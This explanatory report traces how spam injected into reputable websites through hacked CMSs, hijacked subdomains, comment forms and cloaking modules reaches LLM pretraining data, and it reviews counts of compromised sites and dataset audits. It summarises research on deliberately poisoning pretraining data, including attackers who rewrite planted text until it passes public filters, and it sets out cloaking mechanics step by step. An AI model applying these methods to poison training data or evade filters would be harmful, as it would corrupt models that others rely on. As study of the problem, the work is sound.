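# Spam injected into reputable web pages as a pretraining data problem

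## How spam on a trusted site becomes training text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, much of it from the public web. Some of this text is spam. A lot of spam sits on sites that exist only to host it, but it also appears on reputable sites. Injected spam is promotional or junk text that someone other than the owner has placed on a website, usually to influence search rankings and sometimes without the owner's knowledge. Examples include casino links at the foot of a ministry's page, made-up reviews on a university's subdomain, and junk comments under a news story.

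Such text reaches a model during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to follow instructions. Most open training collections are built mainly from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages copied by a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically). *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The archive grows every month, and the November 2026 crawl alone holds 2.2 billion pages, by Common Crawl's count. Developers filter this material in a series of steps, called the data pipeline, and spam reaches a model only if it gets through them.

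### Why spammers want someone else's site

A search engine must rank thousands of pages about online casinos, and the pages' own descriptions are a poor guide to their quality. Links are harder to fake. PageRank, Google's original method, scores a page by the links that point to it and gives more weight to links from pages that score well themselves. According to Google's guide to its ranking systems, PageRank is still one of the core systems, and Google also uses signals about the site as a whole, though good site-wide signals do not lift every page. But Google states in its spam policies that it generally assumes a new page matches the quality of the other pages on its domain. A casino page on a hospital's site therefore starts with a reputation that the same page on a new domain would have to build, and a link from the hospital's site to the casino's passes on some of that reputation.

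Around 2019, a BuzzFeed News investigation described Sape, a Russian marketplace where customers rented links on other people's sites by the week or month. Prices ranged from less than a cent to about $17.70, depending on the site's search ranking. Reporters confirmed that hackers had placed links on some of the sites on offer. Sape said it did not welcome hacked sites and blocked confirmed hackers.

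People most often picture injected spam as a hidden link. An intruder gets into a site's content management system, the software the owner uses to edit pages (WordPress is the most widespread), and adds links or sentences to existing pages. One blogger in the BuzzFeed News investigation found insertions in 500 of her roughly 2,000 posts. The intruder can hide the text from visitors by making it white on a white background or setting its size to zero, but the words remain in the HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page.

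Intruders also add whole pages, leaving no sign of the break-in on the owner's existing ones. The new pages may use cloaking, which shows one version to search engine crawlers and another to human visitors. Spammers can also add pages to a trusted domain without a break-in by hijacking a subdomain. For example, a university may point an address such as project.example.edu at an outside hosting service and forget to delete the pointer when the project ends. Whoever claims the abandoned account at the hosting service can then publish under the university's name.

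Comment spam requires only an open form. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, set up private copies of WordPress with its default settings and found that automated programs could post comments without logging in. Some site owners accept spam for money by renting a section of an established site to a third party, as when a medical site hosts an unrelated "best casinos" page. Google has had a policy against this since 2024. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) changed enforcement within the European Economic Area, where Google may now rank such a section separately from its host but no longer penalises it by hand. Rented sections are a borderline case of injected spam, since the owner has agreed to the text without writing it.

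Some junk sites make scraped pages by copying good text from other sites, often adding advertising or links. The other routes put spam on a reputable site, but scraping produces the same kind of training document, in which most of the text is respectable and some is not.

### From the page to the model

The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they filter web text, so the most detailed accounts come from fully open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step behind Dolma 3, the collection the Allen Institute for AI used to pretrain its Olmo 3 models. About 76% of Dolma 3's tokens come from Common Crawl.

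In a hypothetical example, a town council has a 600-word web page. Of those words, 540 explain the rules for bin collection. The other 60 advertise an online casino in the footer, in white text on a white background, and were added by somebody who broke into the council's WordPress account.

The first step is the crawl, which takes only a sample of the web. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, explained in a mailing-list thread, Allison's *URL seeds?* (2024), that each crawl is a stratified sample in which every registered domain is a stratum, and the domain's rank by harmonic centrality sets how many of its pages the crawler takes. To calculate a domain's harmonic centrality, you divide one by the number of link-steps from each other domain to it, then add up the results. A domain that links to the council directly adds 1 to the council's score, and a domain three steps away adds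 a third. Baack reports that Common Crawl chose this measure because its staff consider it better than others at avoiding spam. It probably is, for spam on domains to which few others link. But it doesn't keep out spam on the council's site, which has genuine links from the county and the local paper. If anything, it makes that spam more likely to be crawled, since the many good links that drew the spammer to the site also get more of its pages into the sample. Spam on a hijacked subdomain presumably benefits too, because the subdomain is part of the university's registered domain.

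Baack found that Common Crawl's staff intervene manually in the crawl only for spam, mainly to keep the crawler from getting stuck in networks of linked junk pages. They otherwise leave selection to the archive's users, on principle. Screening by links would also be hard. In Bertasi's thread *Page Rank in 2025* (2025), Nagel wrote that methods that spread trust or distrust along links need very clean starting lists. Such lists are difficult to get because large, good domains may link to spam and spam sites are short-lived.

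The whole council page can drop out at this stage if the sample misses it or if the council's site disallows Common Crawl's crawler. The spam block alone can also drop out, more or less by accident. Common Crawl's *CCBot* page lists the crawler's name and network addresses, so a cloaking script can distinguish it from Google's crawler. Common Crawl will get a clean page if the script shows the casino text only to Google, but not if it shows the text to every crawler. Common Crawl also stores pages as the server sends them, before any JavaScript runs, which is why Graf and colleagues found the text of automated advertisements missing from the archive. Spam that a script loads later would be missing too. The council's block is in the archive because it is plain HTML, and its white lettering doesn't affect a program that reads the code.

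Text extraction turns the HTML into plain text and tries to drop menus, advertisements and footers. This step is the best chance to remove the spam block from the council page while keeping the bin rules. Dolma 3 uses a tool called Resiliparse, which will probably remove the block if the page's code marks the footer as a footer. But many intruders put their links in the middle of an old article, where footer rules don't apply, and when Graf and colleagues tested Resiliparse, it left most comments in. In this example, the council's web designer built the footer out of unlabelled boxes, and the block gets through.

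Next come the heuristic filters, fixed rules that keep or remove a document. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, and the rules together with a language check removed about 85% of them. Most of the removals have nothing to do with spam as such:

| Rule | Share of the pool removed | Effect on the council page |
|---|---|---|
| Banned words in the web address | 0.9% | None: the address is the council's own |
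| Too short or too long | 40.4% | None at 600 words |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 22.1% | None: the block consists of words |
| Heavy repetition inside the document | 12.5% | Unlikely, unless the block repeats one phrase many times; then the whole page goes |
| Lines with many digits or stock phrases | 2.8% | Could delete the block alone |
| Language other than English | 2.4% | None if the block is in English |
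| Suspicious sentences | 3.7% | None or the whole page, depending on punctuation |

The address rule works better on injected pages than on injected blocks, because a spammer who creates a new page often puts the keywords into its address. The line rule is the only one in the table that can remove part of a page and keep the rest. It deletes lines or paragraphs with too many digits or with shop phrases such as "items in cart", so it might remove a block of bonus percentages and numbers of free spins.

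A small classifier identifies language by estimating how likely a document is to be English, and Dolma 3 keeps documents that score above 0.65. Ettinger and colleagues run this step after most of the rules to save computing time, though many descriptions of pipelines put it first. The filter would remove an injected page written wholly in Indonesian, but if only the casino block were in Indonesian, nine tenths of the page would still be English and the page would probably pass with the block in it.

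Whether the rule about suspicious sentences removes a page can depend on how the spam is divided into sentences. The rule flags sentences with many capitalised words or with certain banned patterns, and discards the document when at least 20% of its sentences are flagged. Suppose the bin rules take up 30 sentences and the casino text is 60 words, all capitalised. If the casino text is written as four sentences, 4 of 34 are flagged, about 12%, and the page stays. If the same words are written as ten short slogans, 10 of 40 are flagged, or 25%, and the pipeline discards the whole page, including the bin rules.

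Dolma 3 removes exact and near copies in three stages, a process called deduplication. The first stage removes exact copies and shrinks the collection from 38.7 to 12.8 billion documents. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) reports an argument from the search marketing trade that well-linked sites have more weight in training data because the crawler visits them more often, so they appear in more monthly archives. Removing exact copies reduces this advantage, since ten captures of an unchanged page then count as one. Well-linked sites keep some advantage because Common Crawl takes more different pages from them.

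The second stage looks for near copies. It compares documents by Jaccard similarity, the number of short word sequences that two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. Suppose that the crawler captured the council page once before the break-in and once after. The clean version has 538 three-word sequences, and the hacked version has the same 538 plus 60 more (the pipeline counts tokens instead of words, which changes little). The similarity is 538/598, about 0.90, well above the procedure's target of 0.80. The step runs separately on 32 portions of the data. If both versions fall in the same portion, they count as duplicates, and the pipeline keeps the one with the latest crawl date, which is the hacked one. If the council had cleaned its site before a third capture, the pipeline would keep that clean copy instead.

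The third stage removes repeated strings inside documents, with a threshold of 500 bytes. A 60-word casino advertisement in English is roughly 360 bytes, so it is too short to be removed on its own, even if the same spammer has pasted it onto a thousand sites. It would be removed only if the text next to it were also repeated, for instance if every page on the council's site carried the same address and opening hours just above the casino links, so that the repeated stretch passed 500 bytes. Even then, the procedure leaves at least one copy of each repeated string in the collection.

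A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document so that developers can remove those below a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues trained theirs to distinguish question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations from a sample of ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how closely a page resembles a helpful explanation, and a clear page about bin collection days may score well. Spam can lower the score, but its effect is limited when it makes up only a tenth of the page. The pipeline sorts pages into 24 topics, drops the lowest-scoring 40% within each, and repeats the best pages up to seven times. It keeps or drops each page whole, so if the page is among the best, the model may be trained on the casino advertisement seven times.

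The pipeline's general weakness is that only extraction, the line rule and the search for repeated strings can remove part of a page. Every other step keeps or discards the whole document. Graf and colleagues similarly point out that current pipelines do not separate a page's own text from visitors' comments.

The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units a model reads, without removing anything. Each token is a word, part of a word or a short phrase from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build that vocabulary beforehand from character sequences that are frequent in a sample of text, so a spam phrase that is common enough in the sample can get its own token. Outsiders can look for these polluted tokens, whose presence in the vocabulary reflects spam in the underlying text, even when the training data is secret.

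The spam block is roughly 80 tokens in a training mix of 5.93 trillion, or about one in 74 billion. Each time the model trains on it, casino words become very slightly more probable after a council's address. The concern is spam that repeats the same few phrases across a great many pages, since one block on one page has no consequence.

### Spam for search engines and text for models

The person who broke into the council's account wanted Google to count a link and did not care whether the words survived Resiliparse or made a good training document. Injected spam reaches models by accident, whereas planted text is placed on the web in order to change what a language model learns. Graf and colleagues study planted text. Their imagined attacker posts comments on many sites so that a future model will favour one company over its rival, or will answer certain questions with nonsense. Such an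 attacker can run the publicly available filters on a draft and rewrite it until it passes, which the casino spammer has no reason to do. Researchers describe the amount of planted text by its poison rate, the share of training tokens that come from it.

Evidence about planted text applies only partly to injected spam. Both go through the same pipeline, which will probably treat a spam comment much like a planted comment of similar length and fluency. Their effects on a model may differ more, because planted text makes one claim consistently and in good sentences, while much spam consists of brand names and links.

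It may also be getting harder to tell spam meant for search engines from spam meant for language models. Google now counts attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results as spam. Burns describes marketing consultants who use Common Crawl's link data to study why chatbots recommend some sites so often, and who suspect that the training data is the reason. Studying link data is very different from writing on other people's websites, but it shows that people who sell visibility have begun to see training data as a place to promote clients. A casino advertisement in a footer looks the same whether it was meant for a search engine or a language model.

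The pipeline's rules are not enough to determine how much injected spam gets into the training data, or how it affects the model. The council page could have been kept without its advertisement, kept with it, or dropped, depending on a label in the footer's code, the date of the last crawl and the number of full stops in the 60-word casino advertisement.

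## Measurements of hacked and hijacked websites

The amount of injected spam that enters the pipeline depends first on how many reputable sites carry it, and nobody has counted these sites across the whole web. Security researchers have produced counts for one country, one kind of hosting or one criminal group. Some studies count servers, while others count sites or individual web addresses. One server can host many sites and one site can hold thousands of spam pages, so the totals cannot be added.

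### Gambling pages on Indonesian sites

Indonesian law prohibits almost all gambling, so casino operators advertise on other people's websites. Zagi, Digdo and Shalannanda (2025), in *Just Dork and Crawl*, looked for such advertising on sites under Indonesia's .id domain from 27 May to 25 June 2025. A tool from Cyber Army Indonesia, where Digdo works, searched Google every two hours for nine words common in gambling spam, such as "slot", "judi" (gambling) and "gacor" (slang for a machine on a hot streak). A crawler then visited each page in the results, saved its HTML, counted the nine words and returned regularly to count them again.

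The search produced 453 pages. Of these, 15 failed to load and 92 were false alarms, which leaves 346 confirmed pages on 147 websites. The paper's abstract reports 453 defaced pages, but that is the count before checking. The word "bet" caused 60 false alarms because the search also matched "between" and "beta", while "gacor" caused none.

Universities and other academic bodies owned 65 of the 147 sites, and government bodies owned 39. On most sites the search found only one spam page, and the most it found on any site was 33. One university page contained the word "slot" 715 times.

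Much of this text was invisible to visitors. On 51.7% of pages the intruders used a style setting that stops the browser from displaying a block, and on 22.8% they placed the text far outside the visible screen. Like white lettering, both methods leave the words in the HTML, where a crawler will collect them.

Half of the defaced pages that were cleaned were clean within 33 hours of detection, though the mean was 75 hours because some took weeks. A crawler that visits a page once in a 30-day month, at a random moment, has less than a 5% chance of catching a defacement that lasts 33 hours. Relapses raise that chance, and 150 pages relapsed. Another 67 pages were never clean during the month.

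These times are rough because Zagi and colleagues counted a page as clean whenever the keywords disappeared, even if their crawler could not reach the page. One page went through 112 cycles of defacement and repair, or about one every six hours, probably because the server was unreliable rather than because an administrator kept repairing the page. Cloaking may also have misled the crawler. It loads pages as a browser would, so a site that showed its spam only to Google would probably have been counted as a false alarm.

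The study also can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many .id pages Google had indexed or how many hacked pages used other words. It gives a minimum count for one month and shows which kinds of site the spammers reach.

### Hijacked subdomains

Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, worked from a list of domain names instead of a keyword search, so the share of names affected can be calculated. In January 2020 they began to monitor 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud hosting services and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. The list grew to 3.1 million over three years. Every week the team downloaded each site's home page and, where needed, its sitemap, the list of pages that a site publishes for search engines.

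Owners often redesign their sites, so a changed home page is weak evidence of compromise. The researchers instead looked for unrelated organisations whose sites changed in the same way at about the same time. Hundreds of inactive domain names came back online with near-identical maintenance notices, some with the misspelling "Comming soon", and also hosted thousands of other pages. The researchers built signatures from the keywords, sitemap features and links in such cases, and discarded any that also matched harmless sites.

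The study found 20,904 hijacks on 17,698 different names, about 0.6% of the names on the final list. The victims included 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and universities had 264 hijacked subdomains. Every hijack exploited a service that lets customers choose the name of their hosting space, so a stranger can register an abandoned name again. The study found no hijacks at services that assign names or addresses at random, where a stranger would need luck to get the right one.

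The study's most quoted figure is that 75% of the collected HTML samples contained some form of search manipulation. The researchers examined 100 samples by hand, then used keywords to find similar content in the rest. They collected 54,325 home pages from the 17,698 names and counted each sample separately, so a site whose hijackers kept changing its home page counts several times. About 62% of the manipulation consisted of doorway pages, which are designed to rank well and send visitors to another site. Most of these were about gambling and included Wikipedia text on the subject, so they also count as scraped pages.

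The sitemaps listed 492 million pages, an average of 31,810 per site. The total is more than a fifth of the number of pages in Common Crawl's November 2026 crawl. But the team counted the pages from the sitemaps and did not download all of them, and Common Crawl takes only a limited number of pages from any one domain.

Hijacks also last longer than the Indonesian defacements. Many ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted over 65 days, long enough to span two monthly crawls. Abandoned subdomains have no regular visitors to complain, and their owners have usually forgotten them.

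Cyble's *Borrowed Trust* (2026) describes a more recent campaign that put Thai gambling pages on the domains of 163 organisations in more than 30 countries. *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* counts over 630,000 web addresses on hijacked subdomains of the Brazilian government. These figures are not directly comparable, because one counts organisations and the other counts web addresses. At the average number of pages per subdomain that Frieß and colleagues found, 630,000 pages would fit on about 20 subdomains.

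### Campaigns on hacked servers

Security companies usually start from malware on a customer's machine and trace it to other victims, so their counts cover only the part of one group's activity that the company could trace.

The biggest recent server count, from Elastic Security Labs, is more than 1,800 infected Windows servers, 82% of them in China and Vietnam. Government bodies made up about 8% of the victims. In November 2025, Elastic investigated a break-in at a multinational organisation in Southeast Asia, where the intruders installed their malware less than 17 minutes after first gaining access. The malware, BADIIS, is an add-on module for IIS, Microsoft's web server software. Elastic identified the infected servers by following lists of links that the attackers kept on their own servers. It connects the campaign to a group that Cisco Talos identified in April 2025, which picks servers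 with a good reputation in their region.

ESET found a similar module on at least 65 Windows servers, mainly in Brazil, Thailand and Vietnam. The count combines detections on ESET customers' machines between December 2024 and April 2025 with results from an internet scan in June 2025. ESET named the group behind the module GhostRedirector.

Check Point Research described another group, Gambling Goblin, in September 2026. *Gambling Goblin Turns Brazilian Government Sites Into SEO Weapons* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group has used hacked Brazilian government and education sites since mid-2025. Its victims include a ministry, a state legislature and several courts of accounts, but town administrations make up the largest share. Local news organisations and healthcare providers were also affected. The article gives no total. *Rede chinesa invade sites '.gov.br' em fraude de apostas online*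 (Giraldo, 2026) reports that the government said it had no record of leaked personal data and that each agency's technical staff must repair its servers. CERT.br, Brazil's national computer emergency response team, has tracked the technique since late 2023.

By far the highest number of hacked sites comes from the security company Malanta, which mapped a gambling network aimed at Indonesians. Help Net Security's *Massive gambling network doubles as hidden C2 and anonymity infrastructure, researchers say* reports Malanta's count of 90,125 hacked websites and 1,481 hijacked subdomains. Most of the network's domains, however, are 236,433 that the operators bought themselves, and spam on those is outside the definition of injected spam.

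| Source | Count | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Zagi and colleagues | 346 pages on 147 sites | Google keyword search, then repeated visits, May–June 2025 |
| Frieß and colleagues | 17,698 domain names | Weekly checks of up to 3.1 million names from 2020, over three years |
| Elastic Security Labs | Over 1,800 servers | The attackers' own lists of links, after a break-in in November 2025 |
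| ESET | At least 65 servers | Customers' machines and an internet scan, December 2024–June 2025 |
| Help Net Security | 90,125 sites and 1,481 subdomains | Malanta's map of one network, active for at least 14 years |
| Cyble | 163 organisations | Investigation of one campaign, published June 2026 |
| *Widespread gov.br Subdomain Abuse* | Over 630,000 web addresses | Investigation of one server that generated the pages |

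Some sites may also be counted more than once, because Indonesian gambling spam appears in the first two rows and in Malanta's map, and several groups work in Brazil and Vietnam.

### The market in hacked links

Sape, the Russian marketplace that BuzzFeed News investigated, rented out individual links. Newer operations sell search promotion instead. ESET describes GhostRedirector's module as search fraud offered as a service. The operator chooses an outside website to promote, and every infected server then links to it, so the customer never has to deal with a hacked site.

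Other operators earn commission. Frieß and colleagues describe a scale of payments that starts with a small amount for each visitor sent to a gambling site, rises if the visitor opens an account, and rises again if they spend money. Some hijackers also display advertisements on the hijacked pages. Cisco Talos found that the group it tracks also searches servers for passwords and certificates, possibly to resell them, so spam may be only part of what the group earns from a break-in.

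Most of the links that BADIIS adds to a hacked page lead to other addresses on the same domain, and the rest lead to other infected sites. Each new site therefore adds its reputation to the whole network, which gives operators a reason to hack the websites of many small town councils even if no single one has much influence on Google's rankings.

Operators can change what they promote without breaking in again. Among the 8,837 outside addresses that Zagi and colleagues found on the Indonesian pages, the most widespread domain was heylink.me, a link service. They suspect that the attackers used such services to manage and hide the final destination. BADIIS downloads the links themselves from the attackers' server. Two captures of the same hacked page, taken a month apart, could therefore advertise different casinos.

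### How cloaking works

In 2011, Wang, Savage and Voelker built a crawler to detect cloaking, where a site shows search engines different content from what it shows visitors. The crawler requested pages from search results both as a search engine and as a browser, and compared the two copies for more than five months. In current campaigns, attackers have mostly moved cloaking from the site's pages into the web server software.

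Steding-Jessen and Hoepers (2025), in *Fighting Malicious SEO Campaigns at a National Level*, a talk by two members of CERT.br, set out the attack in eight steps:

1. The attacker sets up a control server that supplies the spam.
2. The attacker breaks into a legitimate website and adds a malicious module to its web server program.
3. Googlebot, Google's crawler, requests a page from the site.
4. The module fetches spam from the control server and returns it to Googlebot.
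5. Somebody searches Google for betting or casinos.
6. Google lists the hacked site among the results.
7. The searcher clicks on the link.
8. The module fetches content from the control server again and sends the searcher to the betting site.

Anyone who reaches the site another way gets the normal page. The module tells visitors apart by the user agent and the referer, two fields that a request can carry. The user agent names the requesting program, such as Googlebot or a version of Chrome. The referer (misspelled this way in the HTTP standard) is the address of the page where the visitor clicked the link.

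In the talk's example, a hacked Brazilian education site had an address that supposedly led to a video about Barcelona and Real Sociedad. An ordinary request returned a "page not found" message, but the same request with Google Brazil as the referer returned a five-second countdown followed by a betting site. The betting site's address ended in a channel number, probably so the casino could credit whoever sent the visitor.

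Owners rarely notice the spam, because they usually type in their site's address or use a bookmark. They also can't find it in the site's files, because the module creates it in memory for each request. Techpoint Africa reports the same behaviour on the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court, which looks normal unless a visitor arrives from a Google search for gambling. Steding-Jessen and Hoepers add that few of the administrators they contact reply, and that several who removed the module found their site hacked again two or three days later.

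The talk recommends that the owner request the home page twice with a command-line tool, once normally and once under the name Googlebot, and compare the results. This works from any computer because these modules check only the name, not whether the request really comes from Google. But a difference doesn't always mean spam. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) found that a naive comparison flagged 7.2% of popular sites even when both copies went to the same browser, because headlines, advertisements and timestamps change.

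Campaigns also differ in what they send to crawlers, and therefore in the kind of document a training dataset would get. On an existing page, BADIIS inserts links at the top and leaves the rest unchanged, which produces a mixed document like the council page. When a search crawler requests a page that doesn't exist, the module returns a full page of spam. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) describes a script that sends gambling text to crawlers and then stops the site's own program from running, so the crawler receives none of the site's real content. A filter that judges whole documents is more likely to catch the full pages of spam than the inserted links.

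### What Common Crawl's crawler receives

The attacker's cloaking rule determines whether Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, gets the spam. Security companies have published a few of these rules.

Most of these programs would show CCBot the clean page. BADIIS looks for the names of Googlebot, Microsoft's bingbot, and the crawlers of the Korean search engines Naver and Daum. CCBot would therefore receive the ordinary page without the inserted links, and a "not found" error if it requested one of the invented pages. ESET found that GhostRedirector's module responds only to Googlebot or to visitors from Google, and only at web addresses that fit certain patterns.

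Sucuri's *Hiding spam from Ahrefs and Majestic* quotes an older, looser rule that serves spam to any program whose name contains "googlebot", "msnbot", "yahoo", "search", "bing", "ask" or "indexer". CCBot contains none of these, but OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, would accidentally match "search". The variant in the post's title hides the spam from Ahrefs and Majestic, two companies that sell data about links. If an attacker's rule only lists programs to exclude, CCBot will get the spam unless it is on the list.

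If the published cloaking rules are typical, Common Crawl should miss most cloaked spam. The spam it does collect would then come mainly from sites that serve it to every visitor, such as the Indonesian pages with hidden text and most of the hijacked subdomains, where the hijacker has no genuine page to keep showing people. This inference rests on a handful of malware families, and an attacker can add Common Crawl's crawler to the list of those served spam in seconds.

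The nearest thing to a direct test is the study by Chen and colleagues. In October 2026 they requested pages from popular websites under 15 different names, including CCBot, and compared each response with what a Chrome browser received within the same minute or two. Only the name differed. They also slipped in an extra Chrome request at a random point, to learn how often a page changes by itself. Usable results came from 4,705 sites:

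| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| An invented research crawler | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| CCBot | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Sites refuse crawlers much more often than they show them altered pages. A quarter of the sites refused CCBot, which would keep out both their good text and any spam. The real figure may be lower, since many sites refuse anyone who uses a crawler's name from an unlisted network address. When the researchers had Anthropic's genuine fetcher request pages that had refused their imitation of it, it received 77% of them. Common Crawl also publishes its addresses, so the real CCBot may get through more often than the imitation did.

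In the last column, CCBot and the invented crawler differ by only one percentage point, so most sites that alter their text for CCBot probably do so for any unfamiliar program. Much of the alteration was harmless, such as a shorter version of the page. But one major news publisher added a bank's sponsored text to the page it sent to every AI crawler name in the test, including CCBot, and left it out for browsers and Googlebot. The text was there by arrangement, so it isn't injected spam, but it shows that some sites already serve promotional text to AI crawlers and withhold it from Google.

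The study provides little evidence about hacked sites. The researchers did not select for them, and they requested only each site's home page and up to two pages linked from it. Home pages rarely link to the pages that spammers create, at least in the version that a browser receives.

There is also evidence that CCBot stores junk text that servers send it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl for the output of tools that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers worthless or misleading text. The crawls from January to June 2026 held 564 distinct documents from the sites under study and another 4,353 from two sites run by the developer of one such tool. The site owners planted this text themselves, so the finding doesn't settle what a hacked ministry website would send to CCBot.

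Anyone with a list of confirmed hacked sites could test, with little effort, whether cloaked spam reaches Common Crawl. They could repeat CERT.br's check and add a third request under the name CCBot, ideally from one of Common Crawl's own addresses. No such test appears to have been published, so the share of cloaked spam that reaches the archive is unmeasured, and counts of hacked sites can't be converted into an amount of spam in training data. The 1,800 servers infected with BADIIS might contribute no spam to Common Crawl, while one forgotten subdomain with 30,000 uncloaked casino pages could contribute as many of them as the crawler's limits allow.

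## Inspections of training datasets, and the problem of copied pages

Researchers can also look for injected spam by sampling the training data itself, since several large datasets are free to download. Most people who have inspected these datasets were looking for hate speech, pornography or other harmful text. None appears to have counted reputable pages that carry injected spam.

### Early audits

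Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, sampled a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's November and December 2020 crawl, which gave about 5.8 million pages after a language filter. Three automatic detectors flagged 4.0%, 5.2% and 6.4% of the pages as hate speech. A search for sexual content, using a list of phrases from adult websites, found at least one of the phrases in 2.4% of pages.

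The study also tested a common quality filter, which scores a page by how well a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts its words. Among the best-scoring third of pages, 0.42% contained three or more of the sexual phrases, compared with 3.11% of the worst third. The filter was much less effective against hate speech, and one detector flagged slightly more pages in the best third than in the worst. The study did not count spam, and these rates are a poor guide to how well the filter would remove it, because a filter that removes one kind of unwanted text can be useless against another.

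Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. They sorted the text by website and found that the largest source was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of the text in those patents is probably machine-translated. US government sites also supplied a significant portion of C4. Sorting by website reveals unexpected sources like these, but it counts a casino page on a hacked agency's site as government text.

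Some newer audits are larger but still focus on harm. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label three million pages, and found toxic content in 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages, 2.1% of the C4 pages and 3.9% of the FineWeb pages. FineWeb is a 15-trillion-token English dataset built from 96 crawls (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

### Counts of spam and advertising

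*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful count of spam pages in an English dataset. Its tool, WebOrganizer, assigns every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as news article, tutorial or product page. The "Spam / Ads" format covers pages that consist mainly of spam, keyword stuffing or short advertisements, or that have no apparent purpose. The researchers had a large language model label about 80,000 pages and trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. They then ran the classifier on 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already passed heuristic filters and deduplication.

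Spam and advertising pages made up 2.2% of this text, or about 4.4 billion tokens. Selecting pages with a quality classifier reduced the share to 0.5% when the classifier favoured educational text, and to 1.4% when it favoured text resembling chatbot conversations.

The 2.2% figure is rough. On pages where the large model was confident of the format, the small classifier agreed with it 92% of the time, but only 80.5% of the time for the worst format. Small error rates matter a lot for a rare label. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of the good text as spam, those errors alone would account for almost half of the count.

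The 2.2% figure also leaves out most injected spam, because each page gets only one format and the large model was told to choose the most prominent. Nine tenths of the hypothetical council page is about bin collection, so it would probably count as customer support, and its 60 casino words would add nothing to the figure. The topic labels don't isolate casino spam either, since gambling shares a category with video games and board games.

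Labeling whole domains is even less precise. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes an English dataset built from 184.9 billion documents. Removing exact duplicates left 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult domains then removed 5.5% of those, or about 2.3 billion. A hacked council website would not normally be on such a list, and adding it would also remove the council's genuine pages.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) comes closer to what is needed. Its 23.6 billion documents have labels for the page formats that Wettig and colleagues devised, and a document that fits two formats can have a second label. The labels are public, so anyone could list the pages whose first label is a respectable format and whose second is spam. The list would probably include pages with long blocks of spam but miss those with only a few spam links.

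Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025), in *FinerWeb-10BT*, labelled lines instead of pages. They split 20,000 FineWeb documents into 328,472 lines and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in batches of up to 15. The model marked each line as clean or briefly described what was wrong with it. The researchers merged the descriptions into eight categories, and 7,339 lines (2.23%) were classed as promotional and spam content. Two people checked the labels in 50 documents. Their agreement with the model was 0.79 and 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

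Of these audits, only this one would count the casino block on the council page. But the category also covers a shop's own "buy now" line, and the model classified lines without the page's address, so it often lacked the information to tell whether an advertisement belonged there. The totals also don't show how the lines were distributed across pages. The 7,339 lines could come from about 450 pages of pure spam, at the sample's average of 16 lines per document, or from 7,339 good pages with one bad line each. The match with Wettig and colleagues' 2.2% is a coincidence, since they measured tokens on spam pages and Henriksson and colleagues counted lines on all pages.

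Researchers can also search a dataset for pages they already know to be junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did this with the output of Nepenthes, a tool that leads crawlers into a maze of generated pages. Two of Common Crawl's 2025 crawls had captured 36 of these pages, and a search of the 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls found one. Researchers could run the same search with a list of hacked pages and their capture dates, and *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes an index built for finding problem content in FineWeb. This would probably be the easiest way to count injected spam directly.

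The problem may be less severe in English than in some other languages. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) examined six Chinese Common Crawl snapshots from 2021 to 2026 and found about as much polluted text as normal text, or more.

### Scraped and aggregator pages

To make a scraped page, a program copies a news story or encyclopedia article to a new address and adds something that earns money, such as a customer's links or a paragraph of keywords. Some programs also "spin" the text, replacing words with synonyms so that search engines won't recognise the copy. Aggregator pages collect the openings of many articles, usually with links to the full versions.

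Much copying is legitimate, such as when newspapers print the same agency story. *WanJuan-CC* (2024), which describes another English dataset, lists reprinted articles, templated pages and repeated captures among the duplicates in Common Crawl. A deduplication program doesn't distinguish these from scraped pages, so the number of duplicates in a dataset doesn't show how many scraped pages it contains.

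A copy can score as well as the original because filters score pages by their words, and most of the words are the same. Many simple classifiers in effect average the evidence over a document. Suppose the words of a good article average +2 on a classifier's internal scale, casino words average −2, and casino words make up a tenth of the copy. The copy then averages 1.6. The usual conversion to a probability turns 2 into 0.88 and 1.6 into 0.83, so both pages pass a threshold of 0.5.

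Other steps can narrow the gap or even favour the copy. If text extraction drops the scraper's advertisements, the two documents become identical. Added keywords can make the copy of a short article long enough to meet a minimum length that the original didn't. A scraper's new domain won't be on a blocklist until somebody notices it.

### How MinHash finds copies

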